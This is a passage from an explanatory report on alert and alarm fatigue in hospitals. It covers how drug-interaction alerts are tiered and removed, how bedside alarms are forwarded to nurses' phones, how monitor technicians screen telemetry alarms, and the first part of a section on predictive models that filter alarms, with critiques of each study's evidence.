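*Tiering drug-drug interaction alerts by severity increases compliance rates* (Paterno, Maviglia and colleagues, 2009) compared two academic hospitals that used the same interaction-checking service. One sorted its alerts into tiers, with hard stops for the most severe, and the other did not. Across 71,350 alerts for inpatients from February 2004 to February 2005, doctors complied with 29% of alerts at the tiered hospital and 10% at the untiered one.

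Doctors complied with 100% of the most severe alerts at the tiered hospital and 34% at the other. The tiered hospital's software prevented doctors from ordering both drugs together, so the 100% doesn't measure their attention. The moderately severe alerts are a better test because doctors at both hospitals could override them. Doctors complied with 29% of these at the tiered hospital and 10% at the other.

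A presentation slide, *Tiered Inpatient DDI Acceptance Rates*, suggests that doctors at the tiered hospital had less alert fatigue because fewer alerts interrupted them. That may be right, but the study had only one hospital of each kind and no measurements from before the tiers existed, so differences in staff, training or patients could also have affected compliance. Doctors at the untiered hospital were more than three times as likely to comply with the most severe alerts as with moderate ones, so they could evidently tell many severe alerts from moderate ones without tiers.

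Brigham, by contrast, gave up its strong tiers when it changed software. Wright and colleagues compared the last six months of the old system with the first six months of the new one. They counted an alert as accepted if the doctor canceled the new order or stopped the older drug. Acceptance of the most severe alerts fell from 100% to 8.4%, and acceptance of medium ones from 29.3% to 7.5%.

The two systems put different drugs in each tier, so alerts for the same pair make a fairer comparison.

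| Drug pair | Old system: accepted / shown | New system: accepted / shown |
|---|---|---|
| Clarithromycin and simvastatin (hard stop in old system) | 44 / 44 (100%) | 11 / 61 (18.0%) |
| Gemfibrozil and simvastatin (hard stop in old system) | 18 / 18 (100%) | 1 / 27 (3.7%) |
| Ciprofloxacin and warfarin | 133 / 419 (31.7%) | 61 / 341 (17.9%) |
| Citalopram and omeprazole | 212 / 716 (29.6%) | 158 / 1,773 (8.9%) |
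| Amlodipine and simvastatin | 125 / 608 (20.6%) | 139 / 2,391 (5.8%) |

The study gives figures for five drug pairs that the old system blocked with hard stops and the new one only warned about. The hospital's experts had decided that nobody should prescribe these combinations, but doctors overrode 145 of the 173 alerts for them in six months.

The results for medium alerts are harder to interpret. Doctors accepted slightly more alerts for amlodipine and simvastatin in the new system than in the old one, but the acceptance rate fell because the number of alerts for the pair almost quadrupled, although the number of prescriptions at the hospital stayed about the same. Wright and colleagues could not explain such changes. If the new software was repeating alerts that doctors had already considered, the lower rate doesn't show that they had become less careful. The decline looks real for ciprofloxacin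 and warfarin, because there were fewer alerts than before and doctors accepted less than half as many.

Besides having weaker tiers, the new software warned doctors only when they had filled in the whole order and were about to sign it, whereas the old software warned them as soon as they chose a drug. The new software also gathered the alerts for several orders on one screen, where doctors could dismiss them all with one click.

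Wright and colleagues think that the loss of strong tiers probably mattered most. They rely mainly on a study by Paterno and colleagues, which they say showed that acceptance rose after the hospital added tiers to its own software. But that study compared two hospitals rather than following one through a change, so it is weaker support than they suggest. The single click that dismissed everything could have mattered just as much.

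### What a hard stop can cost

A randomized trial led by Brian Strom at the University of Pennsylvania shows the danger of adding many more hard stops, even though they work well. It concerned warfarin and trimethoprim-sulfamethoxazole, the antibiotic in the San Francisco overdose. The antibiotic slows the body's removal of warfarin, so a patient who takes both can bleed.

Between August 2006 and February 2007, the researchers randomly assigned 1,981 clinicians at two academic medical centers in Philadelphia to two groups. In one group, a "nearly hard stop" alert appeared when a clinician ordered either drug for a patient already taking the other. Getting past this kind of alert usually means calling the pharmacy. The other group kept the existing arrangement, in which a pharmacist intervened, according to Penn Medicine, the university's health system. The clinicians' 8,826 prescriptions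 for the two drugs triggered 342 alerts.

The researchers defined the "desired response" as the clinician not reordering the drug within ten minutes. This happened after 111 of 194 alerts (57.2%) in the hard-stop group and 20 of 148 (13.5%) in the control group. But four patients in the hard-stop group got urgently needed treatment late, two of them the antibiotic and two warfarin. The university's ethics board ended the trial after six months.

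If the hard-stop group had responded at the control group's rate, there would have been about 26 desired responses instead of 111. The alert therefore produced about 85 extra desired responses, with one known treatment delay for every 21 of them. Judging whether the benefit outweighed the delays would require knowing how many of the 85 patients would otherwise have bled, which the trial was not designed to measure. Its measure of success could also miss treatment delays, because a doctor who rightly wanted both drugs but took 15 minutes to get through to the pharmacy would have counted as giving the desired response.

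Strom concluded that hospitals should use hard stops "extremely judiciously". In HCPLive's *Do CPOE alerts do more harm than good* (CPOE is computerized order entry), he gives the example of prescribing isotretinoin, an acne drug that causes birth defects, to a pregnant patient. There is almost never a good reason to do this. But a patient on warfarin with a serious infection may need the antibiotic today, and the doctor can manage the risk by lowering the warfarin dose and checking the patient's blood.

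Brigham's old system rated this pair a medium risk and interrupted doctors with an alert they could override. It used hard stops only for combinations that its experts had ruled out, and Edrees and colleagues judged nearly all later overrides of those alerts inappropriate. So a hard stop seems justified for a short list of pairs with no legitimate use, provided a doctor can reach someone quickly in the rare case that the list is wrong.

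### Shared lists of important and unimportant pairs

Few hospitals can spend 20 years building their own list. The US government therefore paid for an expert panel to identify interactions that every record system should warn about, and Phansalkar, Desai and Bell published the resulting list of 15. Most entries cover groups of drugs, so *Evaluating drug-drug interaction information in NDF-RT and DrugBank* expands the list to 360 pairs of individual drugs, involving 86 drugs.

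*Drug-drug interactions that should be noninterruptive in order to reduce alert fatigue* (Phansalkar, van der Sijs and colleagues, 2013) gives a second panel's list of 33 class-based interactions for which hospitals could safely stop interrupting doctors. According to Fierce Healthcare's *Study: Many EHR drug alerts need not be intrusive*, the researchers started from six months of alerts, 158,794 for 4,077 drug pairs. The 33 interactions accounted for 36% of the alerts displayed at one institution, so making them passive there would remove about a third of the interruptions while leaving the information on the screen.

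Other hospitals may gain much less. Researchers later compared record systems in several countries with both lists and found active alerts for the low-priority interactions only in American systems. Those systems had alerts for just three of the 33 interactions, and most of the alerts did not interrupt the doctor. Most of the high-priority interactions triggered alerts, but doctors could easily override them in most of the systems. Doctors overrode between 56.7% and 83.3% of the alerts that required a response.

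A shared list also needs ongoing review as new drugs and new evidence appear. A hospital that edits a commercial knowledge base may have to recheck its changes each time the company sends an update. Phansalkar's panel warned that many hospitals lack the staff for this.

### What happens when hospitals turn alerts off

A hospital can reduce the work of sorting alerts by starting with the most frequent ones. *Reduction of clinical support warnings through recategorization of severity levels* (Parke, Santiago and colleagues, 2015) describes a medical center where a panel reviewed every interaction alert from a three-month period. Using package inserts and other evidence, the panel lowered the severity of 99 of the 201 most frequent alerts.

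In January 2014, Johns Hopkins Bayview Medical Center in Baltimore turned off alerts for drug interactions that First Databank rated "intermediate" and kept those for interactions rated "severe". *The Effect of Eliminating Intermediate Severity Drug-Drug Interaction Alerts* (2019) compared the five months before the change with the five months after. The share of orders that triggered a medication alert of any kind fell from 25.6% to 16.0%.

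The hospital hoped that doctors would pay more attention to the alerts that remained. The researchers looked at orders that triggered only one alert, so they could tell which alert a doctor was answering. Acceptance of interaction alerts rose from 2.1% to 3.9%, an 86% relative increase, but doctors still overrode about 96% of them.

Even this small gain may not reflect any change in doctors' behavior. They accepted 398 of 19,217 interaction alerts (2.1%) before the intermediate alerts were removed and 175 of 4,461 (3.9%) afterward. If they had always accepted 3.9% of severe alerts and about 1.5% of intermediate ones, the removal alone would have raised the overall rate by this much. The researchers could not rule this out because their records from before the removal did not separate the two levels.

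Among the other medication alerts, acceptance of duplicate-drug alerts stayed at 7.7%, and acceptance of allergy alerts fell from 21.4% to 17.9%. These alerts are a cleaner test of alert fatigue because the hospital had not changed them. If doctors had been suffering from too many alerts, they should have started accepting more of these.

The number of accepted interaction alerts fell by more than half, so doctors had been changing some orders in response to the removed alerts. Many of those changes may have been unnecessary, but the study did not check them.

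Brigham ran a better experiment in March 2016, when it hid the least severe alerts in its new system unless a doctor asked to see them. The number of interruptive interaction alerts fell by half. Acceptance rose from 9.1% to 12.7% for the most severe alerts and from 6.9% to 9.2% for medium ones. Wright and colleagues compared each tier with itself, so these rates didn't rise just because less important alerts were no longer counted, as may have happened at Bayview. The study had no comparison hospital, but it is decent evidence that unimportant alerts were distracting doctors from important ones, though only modestly.

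After the change, doctors at Brigham still saw about 28 alerts per 100 orders, down from about 35, counting warnings about allergies, doses and other matters. Perhaps a much deeper cut would have had a larger effect. At another hospital, three kinds of interruptive alert appeared in only 468 prescribing sessions over 53 months, or about nine a month. Doctors accepted 85.7% of the alerts about drugs that patients must not combine with simvastatin, but only 25.1% of those about drugs that may be unsuitable for people over 65. Doctors evidently respond well to some rare alerts, but they also have to believe the warning.

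### Using test results, doses and other staff

Removing an alert for everyone is a crude solution if the interaction is dangerous for some patients. Many common heart and blood-pressure drugs raise potassium, and two of them together can raise it enough to disturb the heart's rhythm. The risk is much greater if the patient's potassium is already high. One hospital used recent potassium results to set the severity of each of these alerts. Alerts fell from 1,461 to 89, and acceptance rose from 24.4% to 87.6%.

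By these figures, doctors accepted about 356 alerts before the change and 78 after it, so they changed far fewer prescriptions even though the acceptance rate rose. That is good if the other 278 patients had normal potassium and needed their drugs, but less so if some of them developed high potassium a week later. A hospital that adopts such a filter therefore also needs to repeat the test and warn the doctor if the result changes.

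Filters can also use the dose, as in the analysis of statin alerts. *Designing and evaluating contextualized drug–drug interaction algorithms* describes such rules for drug pairs whose alerts doctors at a Tucson hospital had overridden more than 1,000 times in three months. The researchers tested the rules on synthetic and real patient records and published them as flow diagrams and computer code that other hospitals can adapt. A pharmacist can read and check a fixed rule, unlike a predictive model trained on past alerts.

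Companies have been slow to build such filters into their products. A rule about kidney failure has to define the condition, and hospitals define it differently. The knowledge base also needs access to the hospital's laboratory results, which the company doesn't control. Some companies told the panel that hospitals and the makers of record systems had given them little help with this.

The doctor isn't always the right person to receive an alert. Some antibiotics work poorly if patients take them with calcium or other minerals, but patients can safely take both a few hours apart. The nurse can act on that warning when giving the medicines, while the doctor can do little about it when placing the order.

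Pharmacists are the other obvious choice for sorting alerts. In Leuven, doctors accepted most of the pharmacists' recommendations but few of the software's alerts. The pharmacists had first filtered out the irrelevant alerts, and they had read the record of each patient they gave advice about.

This moves the burden to pharmacists, who can also dismiss a correct warning, as one did in the San Francisco overdose. At a hospital that turned off some of its alerts, the share of alerts that pharmacists accepted rose from 4.9% to 15.6%, which suggests they too had been getting many unnecessary ones. Phansalkar's panel also advised against showing pharmacists and doctors different alerts. If a pharmacist calls about a warning the doctor never saw, the two may have trouble understanding each other.

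### Nine Dutch intensive care units

Most of these studies measure how doctors respond to alerts, but the SIMPLIFY trial, published in *The Lancet* in 2024, measured which drugs patients received.

Intensive care patients are especially vulnerable to drug interactions because they take many drugs and their kidneys and liver often work poorly. But staff monitor them continuously, so an interaction that would be risky on an ordinary ward may be manageable in intensive care. The Dutch national knowledge base, which originated in outpatient care, doesn't account for these differences.

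A national panel of intensive care doctors and hospital pharmacists therefore reviewed interactions from the knowledge base, first by questionnaire and then at a meeting. They kept a pair of drugs if doctors should always avoid it or if it needed monitoring beyond what intensive care patients already get. *Potential drug-drug interactions in the intensive care* (Bakker, 2023) reports that the panel judged 40% of the pairs not clinically relevant in intensive care. Even without those pairs, *Clinically relevant potential drug-drug interactions in intensive care patients* (Bakker, Abu-Hanna and colleagues, 2021) found from the records of 103,871 patients that 38% had been exposed to at least one relevant combination.

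Nine intensive care units then adopted alerts based on the panel's list. The trial used a stepped-wedge design, in which every unit starts in the control group and the units switch to the new alerts one at a time, in random order. Researchers can then compare each unit with its own earlier results and with units that haven't switched yet. The trial's researchers chose this design because five units already had interaction alerts, and they thought it unethical to remove them.

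The trial included 9,887 patients between September 2018 and September 2019. Patients received an average of 35.6 high-risk combinations per 1,000 drug administrations in the control periods and 26.2 with the new alerts. This is a 26% reduction, but part of it came from differences between the units and their patients. After adjusting for these factors, the reduction was 12% (95% confidence interval 5% to 18%).

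The alerts also seem to have helped when doctors did combine the drugs. Medical Xpress' *Study shows a computerized decision support system reduces high-risk drug combinations* (2024) reports better monitoring for side effects and shorter stays in intensive care. The better monitoring is expected, since the alerts recommend it. The shorter stays are more surprising, and I would need to see data on adverse events to believe the alerts caused them.

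Preventing a few drug interactions would change the average length of stay only if it saved many days in hospital, and the average can also change over a year for unrelated reasons.

The trial does not quite show that removing alerts made patients safer. In the five units that already had interaction alerts, the new system mainly turned off irrelevant ones, but the other four units had none before and gained some. The 12% averages both kinds of unit, so some of the benefit may have come from adding alerts. Doctors also received training when their unit switched, which could have made them more careful for a while. The main outcome counted risky drug combinations, most of which would not have injured anyone.

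This trial is still the strongest evidence for selecting alerts, because it was randomized and measured what patients were given. The researchers published their lists of drug pairs to keep and to switch off, and they say other units can make the changes by hand with little effort. A unit that copies the lists avoids the expensive expert review but must still maintain them.

### The case for keeping alerts

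The main argument against removing alerts is that a rare interaction can still be deadly, and a hospital may never see enough cases to notice that removing an alert was a mistake. Suppose a pair of drugs seriously injures one in 10,000 patients who take it, and a hospital prescribes it to 500 patients a year (both figures are invented). The hospital would expect one injury every 20 years, so a few years without an injury would not show that turning off the alert was safe.

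By the same arithmetic, if doctors accept 5% of such alerts, it takes about 200,000 alerts to prevent one injury. At five seconds each, that is about 280 hours of doctors' time, not counting any harm from important alerts they miss. Fewer alerts would be needed to prevent an injury if they also led doctors who override them to monitor the patient, as some do.

A high override rate is not enough reason to remove an alert. The blood-thinner alert in Leuven was usually irrelevant, but it correctly flagged a few patients who were on two blood thinners by mistake. Shortening the period in which the software looks for overlapping drugs could remove many of the irrelevant alerts and keep most of the useful ones.

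Experts may also choose the wrong alerts to remove. The Bayview study cites research in which an alert's official severity did not correlate with how many clinicians thought the hospital could safely turn it off. It also cites a study of drugs that lengthen the QT interval. Limiting alerts to the drugs most clearly known to do this would have missed more than half of the patients at risk of a lethal rhythm, without making the remaining alerts more accurate. Much of the danger came from the patients' other conditions, which a severity rating for a pair of drugs cannot account for.

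Hospitals also worry about lawsuits, because a lawyer for an injured patient could point to a warning the hospital had switched off. But keeping every alert carries legal risk too, since the log will show that the doctor saw and dismissed the warning. A hospital can defend itself better if it can show who decided to remove an alert and on what evidence. A published national list supports that decision better than the opinion of the hospital's own committee.

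## Sending bedside alarms to nurses' phones

Unlike a drug alert, which appears on the screen of a doctor who can act on it immediately, a bedside alarm may sound while the nurse who should answer it is behind a closed door two rooms away. Many hospitals therefore use secondary alarm notification, which forwards the monitor's alarm to a phone or pager that the nurse carries. The bedside alarm usually still sounds, so forwarding reduces the noise nurses hear only if the hospital chooses its forwarding rules well.

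### From the monitor to the nurse

When a reading crosses its limit, the monitor sounds in the room and sends the alarm over the hospital network to a gateway, a server that collects alarms from many monitors. The gateway passes the alarm to middleware, software that applies the hospital's rules. *Approaches to Clinical Alarm Management* (Jacques, 2017) explains that middleware can suppress an alarm, delay it, turn it into a short message, or send it to several people. Middleware also has to look up which nurse is assigned to that bed.

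The nurse can then accept or decline the alarm. If nobody accepts it within a set time, the middleware can pass it to someone else, which is called escalation. Some pagers cannot confirm that a message arrived, so the software cannot detect whether the nurse has read it.

The hospital must first choose which alarms to forward. Jacques warns that forwarding won't reduce alarm fatigue unless the hospital limits the number and type of alarms. *A Narrative Review on In-Hospital Alarm Fatigue and Telemetry Monitoring Failure* recommends sending only life-critical events, such as ventricular fibrillation, to phones. That would keep phones quiet, but it would also hold back the slow-heart-rate warning that came before the death in Boston and the low-battery warning that staff in Worcester missed for 75 minutes.

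Choosing who receives each alarm can solve part of this problem. A patient care assistant can reattach a loose electrode, so the nurse doesn't need that message unless the assistant fails to respond. An alarm for a stopped heart can go to the nurse and the charge nurse (who runs the ward during the shift) at the same time.

The hospital can also delay forwarding alarms to phones. Anyone in the room still hears the bedside alarm at once, which isn't the case when the delay is set on the monitor. Jacques suggests a delay for readings that movement disturbs, such as oxygen saturation, but none for life-threatening heart rhythms.

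Some hospitals do not escalate unanswered alarms, so nurses have to hand over their alarms whenever they take a break, leave the ward or put on a gown for an infectious patient. Other hospitals escalate automatically, usually to the charge nurse, who may then receive more alarms than one person can handle. If six nurses each got 40 forwarded alarms in a 12-hour shift and left 35% of them unanswered, the charge nurse would get 84, or one every eight or nine minutes.

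The 40 alarms are an invented figure, but the 35% comes from Philips' *Enhancing nurse alarm management and workflow in a Cardiac Telemetry Unit* (2018), which describes a German hospital that forwarded rhythm alarms to smartphones for 128 days. During the day, 35% of the alarms went past the first phone, and at night 26% did. The median time to accept an alarm was only 8 or 9 seconds, so the median can be short even when many alarms go past the first nurse. Philips sells the system and helped to analyze the data.

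### One alarm, second by second

Suppose a monitor waits 15 seconds before sounding a low-oxygen alarm. The middleware waits another 30 seconds before sending the alarm to the nurse's phone, and escalates it if the nurse has not answered after 60 seconds. The nurse is in another room, wearing a gown and gloves.

| Time from the first low reading | What happens |
|---|---|
| 0 seconds | Oxygen saturation falls below the limit |
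| 15 seconds | The monitor sounds in the room |
| 45 seconds | The middleware sends the alarm to the nurse's phone |
| 105 seconds | The nurse has not answered, so the charge nurse's phone rings |
| 115 seconds | The charge nurse accepts the alarm |
| 175 seconds | The charge nurse reaches the patient after a one-minute walk |

Help arrives after 175 seconds, and 105 of those seconds are delays that the hospital chose. Each delay may look reasonable to the people who set it. But a biomedical engineer may have set the monitor's delay while a nursing committee set the escalation time, so someone has to add up the delays to check the total.

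A button for declining alarms can save much of this time. If the nurse declines after five seconds, the charge nurse gets the alarm at 50 seconds and could reach the patient at 120.

If the oxygen level recovers after 40 seconds, the monitor will have sounded for 25 seconds but no phone will ring. A 30-second forwarding delay could therefore prevent a large share of messages. In the Kenyan newborn unit described earlier, 87% of pulse oximeter alarms lasted 30 seconds or less, so only about one in eight would have reached a phone. Like a delay on the monitor, a forwarding delay can hide repeated short drops in oxygen. A rule that counts short alarms could catch these drops, but nurses would also get more messages about loose sensors.

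### What the message tells the nurse

The Philadelphia ward's text message, with only a room number and the word "monitor", leaves the nurse to guess or walk to the room.

Even small additions to an alarm message help. Jacques compares "HR > 200", which shows only that the heart rate has passed its limit, with "HR = 224", which also shows by how much. A message that adds normal breathing and an oxygen saturation of 99% gives the nurse some reason to think the patient is not in immediate danger, or that the heart rate reading is wrong.

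A trend shows how a reading has changed over time. Oxygen saturation that drops from 98% to 60% within two seconds suggests a slipped sensor, whereas a slide from 96% to 87% over an hour suggests that the patient is getting worse. A waveform lets the nurse check the monitor's interpretation. Most of UCSF's false alarms for a stopped heart had a visible heartbeat in at least one ECG lead, so a nurse could have recognized many of them as false from a short recording if the phone showed the right lead.

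*Faster clinical response to the onset of adverse events* (McFarlane, Doig and colleagues, 2018) tested how much a fuller message helps. Sixteen nurses, in teams of four, each looked after five mannequins with realistic vital signs in a simulated 20-bed ward at the University of Utah. They worked two 90-minute sessions, one with a smartwatch and one without, and half of the teams used the watch first. In each session, a nurse got 30 device alarms, only three of them important, and five patient calls.

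The watch vibrated for every alarm and did not rank them. It showed the patient, the room, the type of alarm, and the patient's heart rate, blood pressure, breathing rate and oxygen saturation. The nurse could check an alarm in two or three seconds with both hands full, and could silence it for 5 or 15 minutes.

The median time to reach the bedside after an important alarm fell 60%, from 8.12 minutes to 3.27, which McFarlane and colleagues call 148% faster. Nurses spent about as much time with patients as before and noticed as many other safety problems.

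However, the nurses also responded faster to the unimportant alarms, with a median of 1.58 minutes instead of 3.62. Response times for both kinds of alarm fell by more than half. If the vital signs had mainly helped the nurses triage, they should have sped up for the important alarms and left the others for later. The simplest explanation is that without the watch the nurses often didn't know an alarm was sounding. In the comparison sessions alarms sounded only at the bedside, so the experiment can't separate the benefit of the vital signs from the benefit of getting any message at all. A third set of sessions, with a phone that showed only the room number, could have separated the two.

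Four of the 16 nurses were slower with the watch, including three of the four who had been fastest without it. The researchers suggest that the watch disrupted those nurses' own strategies. But each nurse's average was based on only three important alarms per session, and people who do unusually well in a short test tend to do worse the next time anyway.

McFarlane worked for Philips, and two other team members had ties to Medvis, a medical visualization company. The US Department of Defense paid for the work, which adapted methods for handling alerts in Navy combat systems. None of this makes the result wrong, but independent researchers should repeat the study on a real ward, with nurses wearing the watch for months.

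### Separate sounds for emergencies

A nurse has to look at a phone to read a message, but can recognize a distinctive sound without stopping work. Ohio State Wexner Medical Center (2021) describes a redesign of the alarms on its nurses' phones, which Emily Patterson and colleagues studied. The alarms had mostly sounded alike. After the redesign, an emergency called by a clinician, such as a "code blue" for a cardiac arrest, had its own tone followed by a recorded voice naming the emergency. Patients' calls for water or medicine had a sound like a futuristic telephone. Alarms from machines had a third sound, and the system waited 20 seconds before sending or escalating them.

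Patterson's team compared more than a year of records before the change with 25 months after it. Response times for emergencies fell by 15% to 59%, depending on the hospital.

| Hospital | Before (seconds) | After (seconds) | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cancer | 18.0 | 15.4 | 15% |
| Main | 26.9 | 22.3 | 17% |
| Cardiac | 127.1 | 52.4 | 59% |

The cardiac hospital gained 75 seconds, which could matter a great deal in a cardiac arrest. The other two gained less than five seconds each. The cardiac hospital started far behind them, so it may have had a local problem that the redesign happened to fix, or that staff fixed in the same period. There was no comparison hospital that kept the old sounds.

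The study described in *Healthcare Alarm Ontology and Science-based Design Improves Alarm Response* measured how long alarms lasted in working hospitals rather than how people react in a laboratory. That makes the figures realistic, but the end of an alarm doesn't always mean that help has arrived. Patterson said the team had "devised a way to save lives", although the published results are about time, not survival.

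These emergencies also differ from monitor alarms because a clinician has already seen the patient and decided to call for help. After the redesign, nurses responded more slowly to the three kinds of heart alarm that monitors triggered automatically, although there were 25% fewer automatic alarms. Part of the slowdown may come from which alarms were counted. The 20-second delay removed alarms that a nurse already in the room dealt with quickly, so the remaining alarms would have a longer average response time even if nobody had changed their behavior. Patterson suggests that fewer alarms helped nurses notice a code blue, but this is hard to confirm because the distinctive new sound was introduced at the same time and seems the more likely cause.

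### Technicians who screen alarms first

Hospitals can also put a person between the monitor and the nurse's phone. This is common with telemetry, in which a patient wears a small transmitter that sends the heart's signal to a central station. AHRQ describes monitor watchers as staff who watch a bank of these signals but don't care for patients. Some are nurses and others technicians.

*Telemetry Monitor Watchers Reduce Bedside Nurses' Exposure to Alarms* (Palchaudhuri, Chen and colleagues, 2017) covers two months of telemetry at Johns Hopkins Bayview Medical Center, the Baltimore hospital that had turned off its intermediate drug alerts. Two medical assistants with extra training watched up to 96 patients at all hours. They had 15 seconds to stop an alarm for a possible lethal rhythm, 30 seconds for an extreme heart rate, and 60 seconds for a loose lead or low battery. If they did not stop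 it in time, the system texted the patient's nurse. If the nurse did not respond within the same time limit, the alarm went to the ward's charge nurse, and then to the charge nurse at the monitoring station.

For a possible cardiac arrest, the nurse's phone would therefore ring after 15 seconds, the ward charge nurse's after 30 and the monitoring station charge nurse's after 45. A system without monitor watchers could ring the nurse's phone immediately, so screening can delay the alert for a real arrest by 15 seconds.

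| Type of alarm | Total | Stopped by the watchers | Sent to a nurse's phone | Share sent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asystole | 2,818 | 1,945 | 873 | 31% |
| Ventricular tachycardia | 3,638 | 2,849 | 789 | 22% |
| Ventricular fibrillation | 498 | 376 | 122 | 24% |
| Fast heart rate | 7,477 | 7,215 | 262 | 4% |
| Slow heart rate | 898 | 881 | 17 | 2% |
| Loose leads | 5,032 | 4,537 | 495 | 10% |
| Low battery | 414 | 248 | 166 | 40% |
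| All | 20,775 | 18,051 | 2,724 | 13% |

The watchers stopped 87% of the alarms, so nurses across the whole hospital received a total of about 45 a day instead of 341. Two watchers, at $17 an hour each, cost about $800 a day, or less than $3 for each alarm they stopped. That seems cheap if the average interruption takes several minutes of a nurse's time.

Alarms for possible lethal rhythms made up about two thirds of those that reached nurses, and none of them led to a call for the resuscitation team. Palchaudhuri and colleagues conclude that these alarms were probably all invalid. A nurse on those wards could therefore get the most urgent kind of message for two months without any of them signaling a real arrest. The watchers may have found these alarms harder to judge, but they also had the least time to do it. Longer time limits would let them stop more false alarms but would also delay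 the response to real arrests.

The study can't show whether the watchers would have caught a lethal rhythm, because none seems to have occurred. Staff called the resuscitation team seven times in those two months. Five calls were for patients who were not on telemetry, and two were for low oxygen, which a pulse oximeter detected. Nobody checked whether any of the 18,051 alarms that the watchers stopped should have gone through. Palchaudhuri and colleagues also cite research from the 1990s in which dedicated watchers improved the detection of abnormal rhythms but did not change most patient outcomes.

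The Cleveland Clinic moved the technicians who watch its heart monitors out of the hospital and into a central monitoring unit. They can call either the bedside nurse or an emergency team, according to Cleveland Clinic's *centralized cardiac telemetry monitoring slashes alarm fatigue saves lives*. Doctors must also give a reason for ordering monitoring. Lincoln Daily News reports that in 13 months the unit monitored more than 99,000 patients, none of them in intensive care, with up to 48 patients per technician. The technicians still contacted hospital staff more than 410,000 times, or about four times per patient, but only after looking at the signal.

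Advisory Board (2019) reports that the unit correctly notified staff of 79% of the heart-rhythm changes that led to an emergency team being sent. It also alerted staff to 27 cardiac arrests, and doctors restored circulation in 25 of those patients. One patient developed a lethal heart rhythm while away from the ward for a scan. A nurse who was called about him remembered that staff located him and reached him within two minutes.

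The result of 25 out of 27 is impressive, but it excludes arrests that the technicians did not flag in time. Patients whose arrest begins with a rhythm visible on a monitor may also be easier to revive. Healio (2016) reports that the study found a prompt response with no loss of safety. That supports moving the technicians off site, but the same program also introduced stricter rules about whom to monitor.

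Adding people to the chain does not necessarily slow the response. In *Effect of Remote Cardiac Monitoring System Design on Response Time*, Segall, Joines and colleagues (2022) simulated dangerous rhythms in two units at each of three hospitals. Responses were faster where the watcher contacted an intermediary, who then told the nurse, than where the watcher contacted the nurse directly. An intermediary may be easier to reach and may know which nurse is free. Responses were also faster in units with the monitoring station on the ward, which counts against Cleveland's arrangement, and slower when nurses felt busier. The study covered only six units, so other differences between them could explain much of these results.

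### How delivery fails

ECRI ranked badly configured secondary notification fourth on its list of health technology hazards for 2018. In one incident ECRI described, according to the patient-safety group PPAHS, a system that sent every alarm to everyone in a care unit became overloaded, so some alarms arrived late or not at all. Sending each alarm to ten phones to make sure somebody sees it also multiplies the messages by ten, and nine of the ten people get an alarm for someone else's patient. Each person may assume that someone else will go, as staff in the Swedish emergency departments did.

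In another incident, alarms stopped arriving because an antivirus update was incompatible with the notification software. Phones also froze or shut down when staff switched between the alarm application and others, such as text messaging. An alarm can pass through several companies' products between the monitor and the phone, and ECRI's *Using Third-Party Software for Alarm Notification* (2017) warns that hospitals may be using some of these products for purposes that the FDA never cleared.

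An alarm can also reach the wrong nurse. Hospitals may keep their staff assignments in several programs. If two nurses swap patients in the middle of a shift without updating the program the middleware uses, each gets the other's alarms, and the middleware still records the deliveries as successful.

In the trial reported in *Testing modes of computerized sepsis alert notification delivery systems* by Dziadzko, Harrison and colleagues (2016), none of the 22 alerts assigned to smartphone delivery reached a phone. Software at a 54-bed Mayo Clinic intensive care unit in Florida searched patients' records for signs of sepsis, a life-threatening response to infection. The trial randomly assigned each of the 48 alerts to a pager, the record system's own screen, or the clinician's iPhone or iPad.

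The delivery software checked whether the hospital's application was running on the phone over a secure connection. Every check failed, most likely because clinicians had not installed the latest version, allowed notifications or opened the application at the start of the shift. They had received instructions, and a pilot test had worked. The alerts reached clinicians only because the researchers had arranged to send them to pagers if the check failed. The researchers stopped the trial early.

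In the remaining comparison, clinicians acknowledged pager alerts after a median of 102 minutes and alerts on the record screen after 169, a difference that could be due to chance. The times also don't show when clinicians learned of the problem, because they had to log in to the record to acknowledge an alert, and some did so only after finishing the recommended first treatments. The message gave only the words "Shock alert: sepsis detected" and a room number, as little detail as the one in Philadelphia.

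A failed delivery is hard to notice, because a phone is also silent when no patient's alarm has gone off. This makes it risky to turn off certain alarms in patients' rooms and at central stations once phones receive them, as Jacques suggests among other measures. ECRI regards the bedside device as the primary means of notification and the phone as a supplement. But if a hospital keeps every bedside sound, the phone adds to the noise nurses hear. A reasonable compromise would be to lower the bedside volume for minor alarms and keep it loud for alarms that signal danger.

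### Whether patients benefit

None of these studies compared deaths or injuries on similar wards with and without forwarding. The Utah simulation suggests that forwarding gets nurses to the bedside sooner when they would otherwise not hear the alarm. Where nurses already have phones, hearing the alarm is no longer the main obstacle. Nurses on the Philadelphia ward received their alarms by phone and still took around ten minutes to answer a typical one. Forwarding every alarm therefore mostly moves the noise from the corridor to the nurse's phone. Forwarding is more likely to help patients if the hospital forwards few alarms and includes enough information for nurses to judge them.

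Important alarms are so rare that filming enough responses to them takes a very long time. Researchers at the Children's Hospital of Philadelphia have since simulated them instead. They send a nurse's phone an unmistakably critical alarm that appears to come from a real patient, while observers on the ward discreetly time the response. The method needs no cameras and tests the network, the staff assignments and the nurse together.

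*Observing sources of system resilience using in situ alarm simulations* (McLoone, McNamara and Jennings, 2023) used 59 simulations of a dangerous drop in oxygen to study how staff manage to respond well. Secondary notification and teamwork were two of the four things that helped. The evidence in favor of phones is modest because it comes from interviews and observation rather than a comparison with wards that had no phones.

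Every drill is also a false alarm, and nurses who get too many may start to doubt real alarms. A few drills each year would do little harm. The best time to run a drill is just after a software update, when it could reveal a fault like the antivirus problem before a patient depends on the alarm.

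## Predictive models as alarm filters and as new sources of alerts

The two medical assistants in Baltimore stopped 87% of telemetry alarms before they reached a nurse. A predictive model can filter alarms in a similar way, by estimating whether an alarm the monitor has already raised is real or worth showing. Hospitals also use predictive models to search patients' records and raise new alerts, for example when someone seems likely to develop sepsis or get much worse within hours.

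When a predictive model filters alarms, the danger is that it will suppress a real one. A model that issues its own alerts adds to those staff already receive, so it has to help patients enough to justify the interruptions.

### How a filter checks an alarm

When an ECG electrode comes loose, the trace can go flat and set off an alarm for a stopped heart. The clip on the patient's finger may still show a normal pulse wave 80 times a minute. A stopped heart can't produce that, so the alarm is almost certainly false. The UCSF annotators compared the signals in the same way by hand.

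An alarm filter automatically takes the last few seconds of every available signal, checks whether each one is clean enough to trust, finds the heartbeats in each, and compares them. Some filters use fixed rules for the comparison. Others learn it from alarms that experts have labeled true or false, and estimate the probability that the new alarm is real.

The pulse wave can cause a filter to make errors too. Chest compressions push blood through the body, so they can produce a pulse wave in a patient whose heart has stopped. Movement can also make the finger clip's signal look like a pulse. If no second signal is clean, it is safest for the filter to let the alarm through.

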